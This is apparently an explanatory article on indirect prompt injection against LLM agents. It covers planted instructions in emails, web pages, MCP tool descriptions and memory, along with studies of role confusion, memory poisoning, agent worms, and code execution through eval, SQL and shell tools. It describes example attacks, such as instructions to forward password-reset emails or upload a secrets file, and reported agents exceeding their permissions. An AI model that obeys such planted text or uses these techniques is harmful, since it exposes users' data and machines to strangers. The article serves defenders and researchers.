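# Unauthorised code execution and data theft when language models act on retrieved content

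## How a language model comes to act on text it retrieves

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model to read outside text and take actions. The attacker writes instructions into something the software will later read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file, and the model carries them out as if the user had given them. Because the software acts with the user's permissions, the attacker may be able to obtain the user's files or run commands on the user's machine without logging in. The attack became practical in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when companies began to connect chatbots to search engines, mailboxes, office documents and code editors.

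### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox or run a command. To make such actions possible, a developer wraps the model in a program that gives it tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like search the web, send email, query a database or run shell commands. The program runs the model in a loop, in which the model chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent.

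*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but an email assistant is an easier example. Suppose a user, Ana, asks for a summary of the newest email in her inbox. The program sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and Ana's request. The model outputs a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool, "read email", and the number of the message to fetch. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The program then performs this tool call by using Ana's login to fetch the message from the mail server. It appends the message's text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model next outputs either another tool call or a message to Ana, which ends the turn.

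If the email comes from Ana's dentist and moves an appointment to Thursday, the model writes a one-line summary and stops. An email from a stranger might instead contain, below two dull paragraphs about parking permits, a line telling AI assistants to send the user's calendar to the sender. That line is a planted instruction, and it enters the prompt the same way the dentist's message did. The model may ignore it, mention it in the summary, or output a call to the calendar tool and then a call to "send email". In the last case, the program performs both calls, again with Ana's login.

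All of this text sits in the context window, the single sequence from which the model produces its next output. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and in Codex each new prompt normally begins with the entire previous prompt. An instruction planted in the third tool result is therefore still there at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the program has replaced it with a shorter version. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, found in their tests that the model usually kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the session.

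Several authors contribute to the context window, and Ana knows only some of them.

| Part of the context window | Who writes it | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The company that serves the model | General rules for the model |
| Developer instructions and tool descriptions | The maker of the application, and outside suppliers of tools | "You are an email assistant", plus a list of mail and calendar functions |
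| User messages | The user | The request for a summary |
| Earlier model output | The model | The call that fetched the email |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the content that the tool fetched | The stranger's email |

Codex assigns a role to each message in its prompt. The role indicates how much weight the content should have, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Codex uses the same "user" role for what the user types, standing instructions it gathers from several sources, and a note on the folder and shell it is working in.

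The tools run with whatever access the user or operator has granted the program. Ana's assistant has access to her mail and calendar. Codex's access includes a command shell on the user's computer. The shell runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Other tools, such as those users add through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting tools to agents), must enforce their own guardrails.

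### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The independent developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, he argues that it is an attack on the applications developers build on top of models, not on the models themselves. His stock example is a translation app that asks the model to translate the following text into French, then pastes in whatever the user types. If a user types an instruction to turn the text into pirate talk instead, the model does so. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person using the app, and in this case it does little harm.

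In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user becomes the victim. Greshake and colleagues observed that earlier research had assumed the user was the one prompting the model, and they examined what happens when someone else does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs with a language model. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Willison had made the same point in May 2023 with an imaginary email assistant called Marvin. In his example, a stranger emails Marvin's owner with a message asking Marvin to find password-reset emails and forward them.

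Both forms of prompt injection differ from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safety training and filters so that it produces what its maker meant it to refuse. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A user who talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden, with no third party's text in the prompt, has jailbroken it.

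The difference matters for defence because a planted instruction can involve an action that safety training doesn't cover. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, and it becomes an attack only because of who requested it. Attackers can also combine the two techniques. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, it ended the session if a user typed in a known jailbreak, but the model complied when the jailbreak reached it through retrieved content.

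### Data that a program treats as a command

Security engineers have seen something like this before. In classic code injection a program takes in data from outside and ends up running part of it as a command. The best-known variety concerns SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Imagine a library website that builds its query by pasting a visitor's surname between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark of their own, followed by some SQL, has closed the surname early, and the database runs the rest as part of the query. The remedy is the parameterised query: the program fixes the command in advance, with a gap in it, and hands over the surname separately, so that the database engine can never read the surname as a command. (A language model may also write the SQL itself, which joins the old problem to the new one.)

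Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. Greshake and colleagues took the comparison further, drawing on earlier work that likened language models to computers that run programs written in natural language. They argued that, if the analogy holds, any text that reaches the model is potentially a program, so processing untrusted text amounts to executing arbitrary code, and a retrieval tool lets strangers submit that code.

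David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally clean fix. SQL injection has been around for nearly thirty years. By his account, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, so the flaw is now rare in websites. A prompt has no separate place for data, because the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, whether they are instructions or data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases. He argues from how the models work, without experiments, and hedges his conclusion ("a good chance", "very possible").

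The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Greshake and colleagues describe the harm, which is that text from a stranger can make the system do things. David C discusses fixing this, but his conclusion covers only the model and leaves open what the program around it can prevent.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests regarding the model as a confused deputy, a program that holds legitimate permissions and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write in its home directory, where the statistics file was. The company's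 billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

The compiler was allowed to write to the billing file for another purpose, but the customer was not allowed to write to it at all. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to state which it was using for a given write. He rejects two obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to name such files. Refusing the billing file by name is not enough either, because its directory holds other sensitive files and the staff may add more. Hardy instead proposes capabilities, each of which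 both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer hands over a capability for the output file, the compiler holds its own for the statistics, and nobody can hand over a capability that they do not have.

Ana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds her login, and it takes requests from her and, in effect, from anyone who can get an email into her inbox. But the compiler's two kinds of write came from different places in the code, so a programmer who saw the problem could attach the right authority to each. An agent's tool call comes out of the context window as a whole, and nothing in the call records which sentence prompted it. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with language models he expects only to reduce the risk and limit the harm. His rule for estimating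 that harm is to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be.

### What the attacker can do, and what follows

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker can only write something that the agent will read, and has no access to the model, its instructions, the user's account or the machine on which the agent runs. Greshake and colleagues find that the attack takes less technical skill and money than older ways of corrupting machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. They could not see the inner workings of Bing Chat, and their attacks often worked in more than one of its three chat modes.

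Some attacks are hard to classify as prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the agent unpacked an archive from the attacker and then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. Willison first classified this as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack" instead. It is a different problem when an agent exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved, as agents did on the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July 2026.

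Three harms matter most once the agent has tools. The attacker may run commands of their choice on a machine they do not control, which is called remote code execution. They may exfiltrate private data, which means having it sent somewhere they can read it. They may also cause a denial of service, making the agent or a system it can reach useless, slow or extremely expensive.

The list in Greshake and colleagues is longer. They adapted it from existing catalogues of cyber threats and ordered it by the threat, so that it would survive changes in technique:

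- information gathering, which includes the theft of credentials, personal data and chat sessions
- fraud, such as steering the user to a phishing page
- intrusion, in which the attacker gains a lasting foothold in the model or the systems behind it
- malware, including planted instructions that copy themselves to other users
- manipulated content, such as false summaries or search results with certain sources missing
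- availability, their heading for denial of service

Fraud and manipulated content don't require the agent to have powerful tools, because they work by influencing what the user believes. The other four depend heavily on what the agent can access.

To show that the threats were practical, Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. They prepared all the content, and the agent had no access to real systems. In one test, text planted in an email made the agent read the address book and forward the text to the contacts, where other assistants would read it, so it behaved like a computer worm. In another, the agent saved part of the attack to its notes. After the researchers reset it, the agent behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from the last conversation,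 which restarted the attack. In a third, the agent fetched new instructions, which were to talk like a pirate, from a mock attacker's server before answering.

The researchers also tested Bing Chat itself, using text that contained an instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. In one session a researcher, posing as a journalist, asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot moved from plans for the day to the user's job, then to whether the user wrote under a pen name. Nobody had told it how to get the name. It later wrote a link for the user to follow, containing a code it claimed to have made from the name.

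These demonstrations show that each outcome was possible on models of early 2023, but not how often it would occur. Even then, one result was weak. Instructions in code comments could alter the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, in small examples, but the effect dropped considerably inside larger programs. None of the tools in the mock application could run a program, so the claim about arbitrary code was still partly figurative. Codex comes with a shell tool as standard, and an agent like that can turn a planted instruction into a real command with a single tool call.

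## How planted instructions reach the model and why it follows them

### The routes in

Ana's assistant read its planted instruction in an email, but any tool that fetches text can bring one in. The danger of each route depends on who can put text there and what the user has to do before the agent reads it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and the examples in the table come from that list. Many are demonstrations by security researchers with no real victims.

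| Route | Who can write there | What the victim does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | Asks something that leads the agent to the page | Hidden text on a page changed the output of ChatGPT Search (December 2024) |
| Email or calendar invitation | Anyone who has the address | Asks the assistant an ordinary question | An email to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user led to data theft (June 2025) |
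| Shared document or chat channel | Colleagues, and outsiders if sharing is open | Asks a question that makes the assistant search the same store | A message in a public Slack channel exposed data from private ones (August 2024) |
| Code repository or issue tracker | Contributors, and often any member of the public | Asks a coding agent to work on the project | A GitHub issue led GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor (August 2025) |
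| Third-party tool | The tool's supplier | Connects the tool | A malicious tool server obtained users' conversations (April 2025) |
| Image or audio file | Anyone who can place a file on one of the other routes | Lets the agent process the file | Text hidden in an image altered GPT-4V's response (October 2023) |

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page usually can't choose the victims, but one page can affect every user whose agent fetches it. Some variants require the victim to follow a link. In an attack called HashJack (November 2025), the attacker put the instructions in the web address, after the hash sign, so the page did not have to be altered.

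An attacker can send an email or calendar invitation to a chosen person, who doesn't have to open it for the attack to work. An assistant that searches the mailbox to answer a question may find the attacker's email and put it into the context window. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in the table, was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only had to use the product normally. In the GeminiJack attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise (December 2025), the attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation with the victim.

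Planted text can also pass through systems that hide its origin. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents (July 2025) used the kind of web form many companies have for collecting potential customers' details. Whatever a stranger types into the form goes into the company's own customer database, and an employee's agent later reads it as a company record.

Public software projects let almost anyone report faults in their issue trackers, but a change to the code normally needs a maintainer's approval. Brodt and colleagues list 21 incidents from 2025 and January 2026, seven of which involved coding assistants. They attribute this share to the assistants' ability to run code and access credentials.

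Looking at a page or document before the model reads it gives little protection, because attackers can write instructions in the same colour as the background or in Unicode characters that reach the model but that the application doesn't display. They can also encode the instructions so that a filter misses them but the model can still decode them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Text from a third-party tool reaches the model through the tool's results and its description. Most such tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose documentation lists Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the products it works with. In MCP, a client is the software the user works with, and a server is a program that offers tools to it. Willison (2025) notes in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that a server is usually a program users install on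 their own computers, not a remote machine.

Suppose Ana adds a server for weather forecasts. Her client connects to it, gets a description of each tool it offers, and adds the descriptions to the context window so that the model can use the tools. Besides the forecast's format, a description might contain an instruction to attach Ana's calendar to every query. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this "line jumping" because the planted instruction is in place before the model has called any of the server's tools.

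Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications must obtain the user's consent before calling any tool, and developers should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce either rule. Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification's page on tools, recommends keeping a human in the loop but leaves the interface design to each developer. The consent rule also covers only tool calls, and the weather tool's description can influence how the model uses Ana's mail tool, which she approved long ago, even if the model never calls the weather tool.

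Reading the tool descriptions once, at installation, is not enough. Embrace The Red's *MCP* explains that clients discover tools while running, so the list can change after the user has approved it. A trustworthy server can also return hostile text, as when a GitHub server passes on whatever a stranger wrote in an issue.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released a major revision in July 2026. According to their post, Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download the main software kits close to half a billion times a month. The revision tightens the rules for logging in to servers and gives servers a simpler way to pause a call and ask the user for confirmation. This helps an honest server check that the user wants to delete something, but someone running a malicious server has no reason to use it. None of the changes in the post separates a tool's description from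 instructions to the model. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months earlier, calls for authentication and input validation around MCP but warns that established defences do not adequately address the risks of agents.

### How a model works out who is speaking

The program assigns roles to parts of the context window, and the model receives these roles as markers around the text. The model's maker trains it to prioritise text according to the ranking of these roles. But the markers are also tokens, which the model processes in the same calculation as the rest of the text, and any effect they have comes from patterns it learned in training. An operating system checks a list of permissions before it lets a program write to a file, but a language model makes no such check before it acts on a sentence.

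Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what the markers do inside the model. They hypothesise that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, so an instruction in a web page gains the user's authority by sounding like the user. They distinguish identifying the speaker from recognising familiar attacks. A model that correctly identified text as tool output could ignore an instruction in it however the attacker phrased it, whereas new wording may get past a model that has only learned what attacks usually look like.

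To measure the role a model assigns to text, they built what they call role probes. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. For each token they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the role from it. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. If t is a token and h_t is the model's internal state at that token, their score for the user role is

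Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

which is the probability, according to the probe, that the model represents the token as the user's text. The other roles have scores of the same form.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

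A larger test more closely resembled indirect injection. Ye and colleagues took text written by users in 200 real conversations and wrapped it in tool markers, as if it had come from a web page. If the markers had determined the role, Userness should have fallen to about zero. Across four open models, it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for tool output never exceeded 20%.

The researchers also tested whether this confusion leads to harmful actions. They gave an agent a command shell and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload the file. Most models obeyed the command in 0–2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, did so in 26%. When the page also contained text imitating the model's own reasoning, every model tested obeyed in 56–70% of attempts.

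In a related test on chatbots, with no agent involved, forged reasoning worked almost as often with absurd justifications (60% of cases) as with plausible ones (63%). Rewording the forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style, while keeping the argument, reduced success from 61% to 10%.

Forged reasoning is an unusual attack, so a further test used ordinary planted commands. It consisted of 1,000 attempts, with the same upload command placed in 212 templates that differed in formatting and in whom they named as the speaker. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command had the lowest Userness and 70% of the time when it had the highest. Templates that claimed to contain the user's words made up 24% of the total but accounted for all of the top 5% of Userness scores.

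These results suggest that the models rank text by its source but misidentify the source. If they ignored roles, Userness would not predict whether they obeyed. The evidence that role confusion causes the behaviour is good but incomplete, because rewording a text can change more than its apparent speaker. However, Userness still predicted attack success after the researchers controlled for the speaker named in each template. They used the probes only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attack rates come from OpenAI models of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer systems.

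Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorising attacks. Their own figure of 0–2% for standard injections shows that this can work well against attacks the model has encountered before. They object partly because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspect must also treat its user's requests that way. Training models to rank instructions by source would have the same problem if the models learned to recognise each source by its style.

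### Building the separation outside the model

David C, who argued that a prompt has no equivalent of the parameterised query, doubts that developers can create one by detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions over data, or marking the data for the model. The probe results support his doubt about marking, because the models largely disregarded the markers. The results don't support his further suggestion that the flaw may be permanent, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether different design or training could give each role a clear internal boundary.

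One reply to David C is that a database engine doesn't detect suspicious surnames either. Instead, the programmer sets the command before the database receives the surname. The program around a language model could similarly limit which tools the agent may use before the agent reads any untrusted content.

David C largely agrees. He recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs, rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person would have. Under this rule, Ana's assistant could summarise a stranger's email, but could not open her calendar or send mail while that email was in its context window.

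This works well for a summary, because Ana's request already determines every step. It is harder if she asks the assistant to move her appointment to the day given in the dentist's email, because the email then has to affect the action. The program could allow a change to that one appointment and take only the date from the email. An attacker posing as the dentist could still supply a false date, but this is no worse than SQL, where a parameterised query doesn't check that the surname is the visitor's real one. The reply is weakest for open-ended requests, such as dealing with everything in the inbox, where what Ana wants done depends on what strangers have written.

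Brodt and colleagues describe delayed attacks on systems that fix a plan before reading untrusted content. The planted text leads one part of the system to pass a conditional instruction to the part that plans, and nothing happens until the user later says something ordinary, such as "thanks". The separation therefore has to cover anything the model writes after reading the text, for as long as the system keeps that output. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

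### Instructions saved to memory

Many agents now keep a memory between sessions, in which they store a user's preferences, facts about the user's work and ways of doing tasks. If a planted instruction gets into this memory, the attacker needs to succeed only once. The agent may still follow the instruction a month later, even if the user has closed the conversation and deleted the email that carried it. Security researchers call planting instructions in an agent's memory "memory poisoning".

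Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which outside text gets written to memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything useful, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
- The conversation grows too long, so the program has the model condense it, and the planted text survives in the summary.
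- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

Some of these attacks need nothing that looks like a command. A web page might state as fact that a company's invoices now go to a new address. An agent with a vague policy of saving relevant information may store this and later act on it. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would miss it. Repetition also helps the attacker, because a model summarising a conversation may treat a repeated claim as important. Saved procedures can become more entrenched with use, because an agent that revises its own procedures treats each run without an error as confirmation that the steps are sound.

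Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and reported an average attack success rate of about 50%. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's memory ended up containing the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that more readily wrote to memory and read from it.

Some earlier demonstrations required a lot from the attacker. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that one well-known attack works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it. More recent work assumes a much less capable attacker. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker can only publish content for agents such as OpenClaw or Claude Code to find, and cannot query the agent or see its output.

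A stored instruction also has to come back and affect what the agent does. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that measured attacks across sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, have since built one. They combined office, travel, banking and chat tasks into 155 sequences, with each task in a new session. In the main test, they planted one text in a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with its remaining tasks. The text could affect those tasks only through memory.

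The table gives their results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. For the last column, a second model had revised the planted text over several rounds to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the text came back from memory | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Acted on it, with the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
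| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the planted text in some form in nearly every run. The exception, Mem0, stored it in 61% of runs, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and loses some detail. The systems differed much more in what they retrieved. A-MEM searches its notes on whole sessions, so it tends to return the planted text along with everything else. Graphiti stores the full session but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it stored the planted text word for word but didn't return it.

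The planted text could also multiply within a memory. After acting on the instruction, an agent sometimes saved a record of having done so, which made the instruction look like established practice. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the planted text drew at least partly on these records. With the revised text, the figure was about 63%.

These rates probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an agent for a long time. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, the agent acted on the planted text in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a low rate per task can still do damage over many tasks. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 45% of the runs.

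### Instructions that spread, and the stages of promptware

Greshake and colleagues made an instruction travel by email in their mock application. In March 2024, a demonstration called Morris II did the same with email assistants that search old messages. The planted text made the assistant copy it into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants would find it. That October, Prompt Infection showed instructions passing directly from one agent to another.

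Later versions persist as well as spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that persuades an agent to alter its own configuration file. The program loads that file into the system instructions at the start of every session, which puts the planted text in the most trusted part of the context window. The text then makes the agent pass it on whenever the agent writes in a channel that other agents read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the attack to agents built on different software, which infect one another through saved files without any human action. It also finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because the attacker's text enters an agent when the agent reads it. In conventional security, read access is usually the safer permission to grant, since reading a file leaves it unchanged.

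Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that attacks like these have outgrown the name "prompt injection". They propose "promptware", meaning malware that takes the form of a prompt, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: it gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid, usually by jailbreaking.
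3. Reconnaissance: it uses the model to find out which files and tools are available.
4. Persistence: it survives beyond the current session, in memory or in a document the agent will retrieve again.
5. Command and control: the agent repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: it steals data, spends money or runs code.

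Many attackers skip or merge stages. An attack that only makes the model forward an email, for instance, may need no jailbreak. Command and control, however, depends on persistence. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions saved to ChatGPT's memory directed it to keep checking GitHub issues for new commands.

The scheme shows several points at which a defender could still interrupt an attack after the planted text has reached the model. Brodt and colleagues also use it to argue that attacks are becoming more elaborate. None of the three incidents they list for 2023 went beyond three stages, whereas several from 2024 onwards reached five. Their count of incidents that crossed at least four stages is inconsistent. It is "at least" 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction, while the rows of their table add up to 22.

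That total depends on generous labelling. Brodt and colleagues count the assistant's automatic retrieval of an email or document as privilege escalation in EchoLeak and GeminiJack, although neither entry describes a jailbreak. They also count an email sitting in a mailbox as persistence. Without the escalation label, each attack would have three stages, the same number as the February 2023 attack on Bing Chat.

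## From planted text to running code

A model only produces text, so a planted instruction leads to running code only if some program executes what the model wrote. Some applications do this by design, passing the model's output straight to a programming language interpreter or a database. Coding agents have a command shell for legitimate work, and planted text can lead them to misuse it. Software projects also run agents in automated pipelines, where an agent may read a stranger's text while running on a machine that holds the project's credentials.

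### Applications that run the model's output as code

Suppose a website offers a calculator that answers questions in plain English. Language models can get sums wrong, so the site has the model write a line of Python and leaves the arithmetic to Python. It works as follows:

1. A visitor types "What is 15% of 80?"
2. The program puts the question into a prompt that tells the model to reply with a single Python expression.
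3. The model outputs `80 * 0.15`.
4. The program passes this text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and shows the visitor the result, 12.0.

Another visitor asks for the word "hello" in capital letters. The model outputs `"hello".upper()` and the calculator displays HELLO. This does no harm, but the site has run code that has nothing to do with arithmetic. `eval` accepts any Python expression, including ones that read files or start other programs, and runs it on the website's server with the website's permissions. Before calling `eval`, the program should have checked that the model's output contained only numbers and arithmetic symbols.

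That visitor made the request directly. But suppose the calculator can also add up the prices in a shared shopping list, and one of the people sharing it writes a line saying that the total is the word "hello" in capitals. The next person to ask for the total may see HELLO, because the model has turned someone else's text into code.

*Generative AI Models* (2024) illustrates the risk with a similar maths website, where an attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

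In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for this flaw in 11 frameworks, which are libraries for building applications on language models. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code, such as `eval`, and works backwards through a framework's source code to find routes to them from the functions offered to app developers. It found 51 routes, and the researchers established that 44 could run code of an attacker's choice.

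The final version of the study, from 2024, reports 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. One of the flaws was in a calculator tool in the Griptape framework. An earlier count of 13 flaws in six frameworks still circulates because works such as *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) quoted it.

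The researchers then tested 51 public apps that seemed likely to use the vulnerable parts. They first checked whether each app really ran code, since a model sometimes produces a plausible result without running any. For this they used problems that a model can't solve without running code, such as computing the hash of a random string (a value derived from the text by a long calculation). Their attacks succeeded on 17 apps, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14 apps they could get a lasting remote command line on the server, and in four of those they could gain full administrator rights.

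The overall success rate of 33% is hard to interpret. Of the 34 apps on which the attack failed, 13 were malfunctioning and 10 couldn't run code at all. Excluding those 23, the attack succeeded on 17 of 28. But the researchers had picked apps that looked vulnerable, so neither figure shows how often the attack would succeed on such apps in general. The attack also succeeded much more often on apps whose source code the researchers could read (14 of 24) than on the others (3 of 27).

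Most of the vulnerable apps had little protection. Seven of the 16 that allowed remote code execution ran the researchers' commands on a plain request. Another seven required wording that overcame the app's instructions or the model's safety training. Only two required code that could escape restrictions on Python.

Such restrictions are hard to get right. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables of data, limited the keywords and functions that generated code could use. The researchers bypassed these limits with ordinary features of Python, which offers many ways to reach the same function. After the developers of another framework, LlamaIndex, fixed a flaw, the researchers bypassed the fix through an outside library that the code was allowed to load. A calculator can avoid this problem because it needs only a few symbols, but a data-analysis app needs most of Python, so its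 developer can't easily list what is safe.

The alternative is to let the code run where it can do little damage. Liu and colleagues counted no vulnerabilities in Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran generated code in a container isolated from the rest of the computer. But other researchers had already found a way to escape the container by overwriting its configuration file. Two of the tested apps ran the code in the visitor's own browser, which protects the server from a malicious visitor. Liu and colleagues say this fundamentally solves the problem, but code that comes from planted text still runs in the victim's browser.

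An attack on the server can also reach the app's other users. The researchers changed the main file in a local copy of a real app so that it recorded every API key users entered to pay for model use and sent the keys to the attacker. The app otherwise worked normally.

### When the model writes the database query

Liu and colleagues typed their attacks into the apps, so their results concern direct injection. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) tested both direct injection and planted text. They first released the work in 2023, and their main experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that year.

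The researchers built a website for job advertisements with a chatbot. When a user asks for the best-paid jobs in London, LangChain, a popular framework, sends the model the question and a description of the database. The model writes an SQL query, and LangChain runs it and returns the results to the model, which writes the answer. The chatbot's database connection had permission to read and change every table.

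With LangChain's standard prompt, the model wrote whatever query the user wanted, including one that deleted the table of users. The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one allowing only queries that read data and another limiting each user to their own records. These stopped simple attacks but not slightly more elaborate ones. To read another person's email address, for instance, the attacker only had to claim to be that person. Both rules failed in all 30 attempts.

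In the indirect attacks, the attacker didn't use the chatbot but posted a job advertisement with instructions in its description, which the model read when another user asked about jobs. In one test, the advertisement made the chatbot reply that there were no jobs. This worked every time with the simpler version of the chatbot, which ran one query per question, and in 60% of attempts with an agent that could run several.

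In a more serious attack, an advertisement made the agent change another user's email address to the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the original question without mentioning the advertisement. The attack worked in all 30 attempts, but the researchers could not reproduce it on GPT-4. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the address changed but the chatbot's answer revealed the attack. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models can still be used in the same design, in which a program runs any query the model writes.

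A parameterised query would not have helped, because here the model writes the command itself and there is no fixed part to protect.

The database can still reject a query that the chatbot should not make. Pedro and colleagues suggest restricting the permissions of the chatbot's connection and having ordinary code rewrite each query before it runs. They also suggest checking queries with a second model, or loading the data the user may see into the prompt in advance so the chatbot does not need to query the database. In a preliminary test on one application, these defences worked without slowing it unacceptably. Read-only permission would have prevented the change to the email address in their example, but not the manipulated answer about jobs, because that attack only required the chatbot to read an advertisement.

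### Tools that build a command from the model's words

An agent can have access to a shell without its developer realising. Suppose a tool that converts documents to plain text takes a file name from the model, appends it to the command that starts the converter, and sends the whole line to the shell. In many shells, a semicolon separates two commands. If the model supplies a file name followed by a semicolon and the command for printing today's date, the shell converts the document and then prints the date.

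*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) discusses a real case of this kind that the security firm Snyk documented in a Model Context Protocol server. The tool appears in the user's client only as one with a harmless purpose, so a user who approves it has no reason to think they are approving access to a shell.

This flaw, unlike the job site's, has a clean fix. The tool's developer can pass the file name to the converter separately, so that the shell never reads it as part of a command. Like the parameterised query, this works because the model supplies only a value. The model can still pick the wrong file, so the tool also needs a limit on which files it may open.

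### Agents that already have a shell

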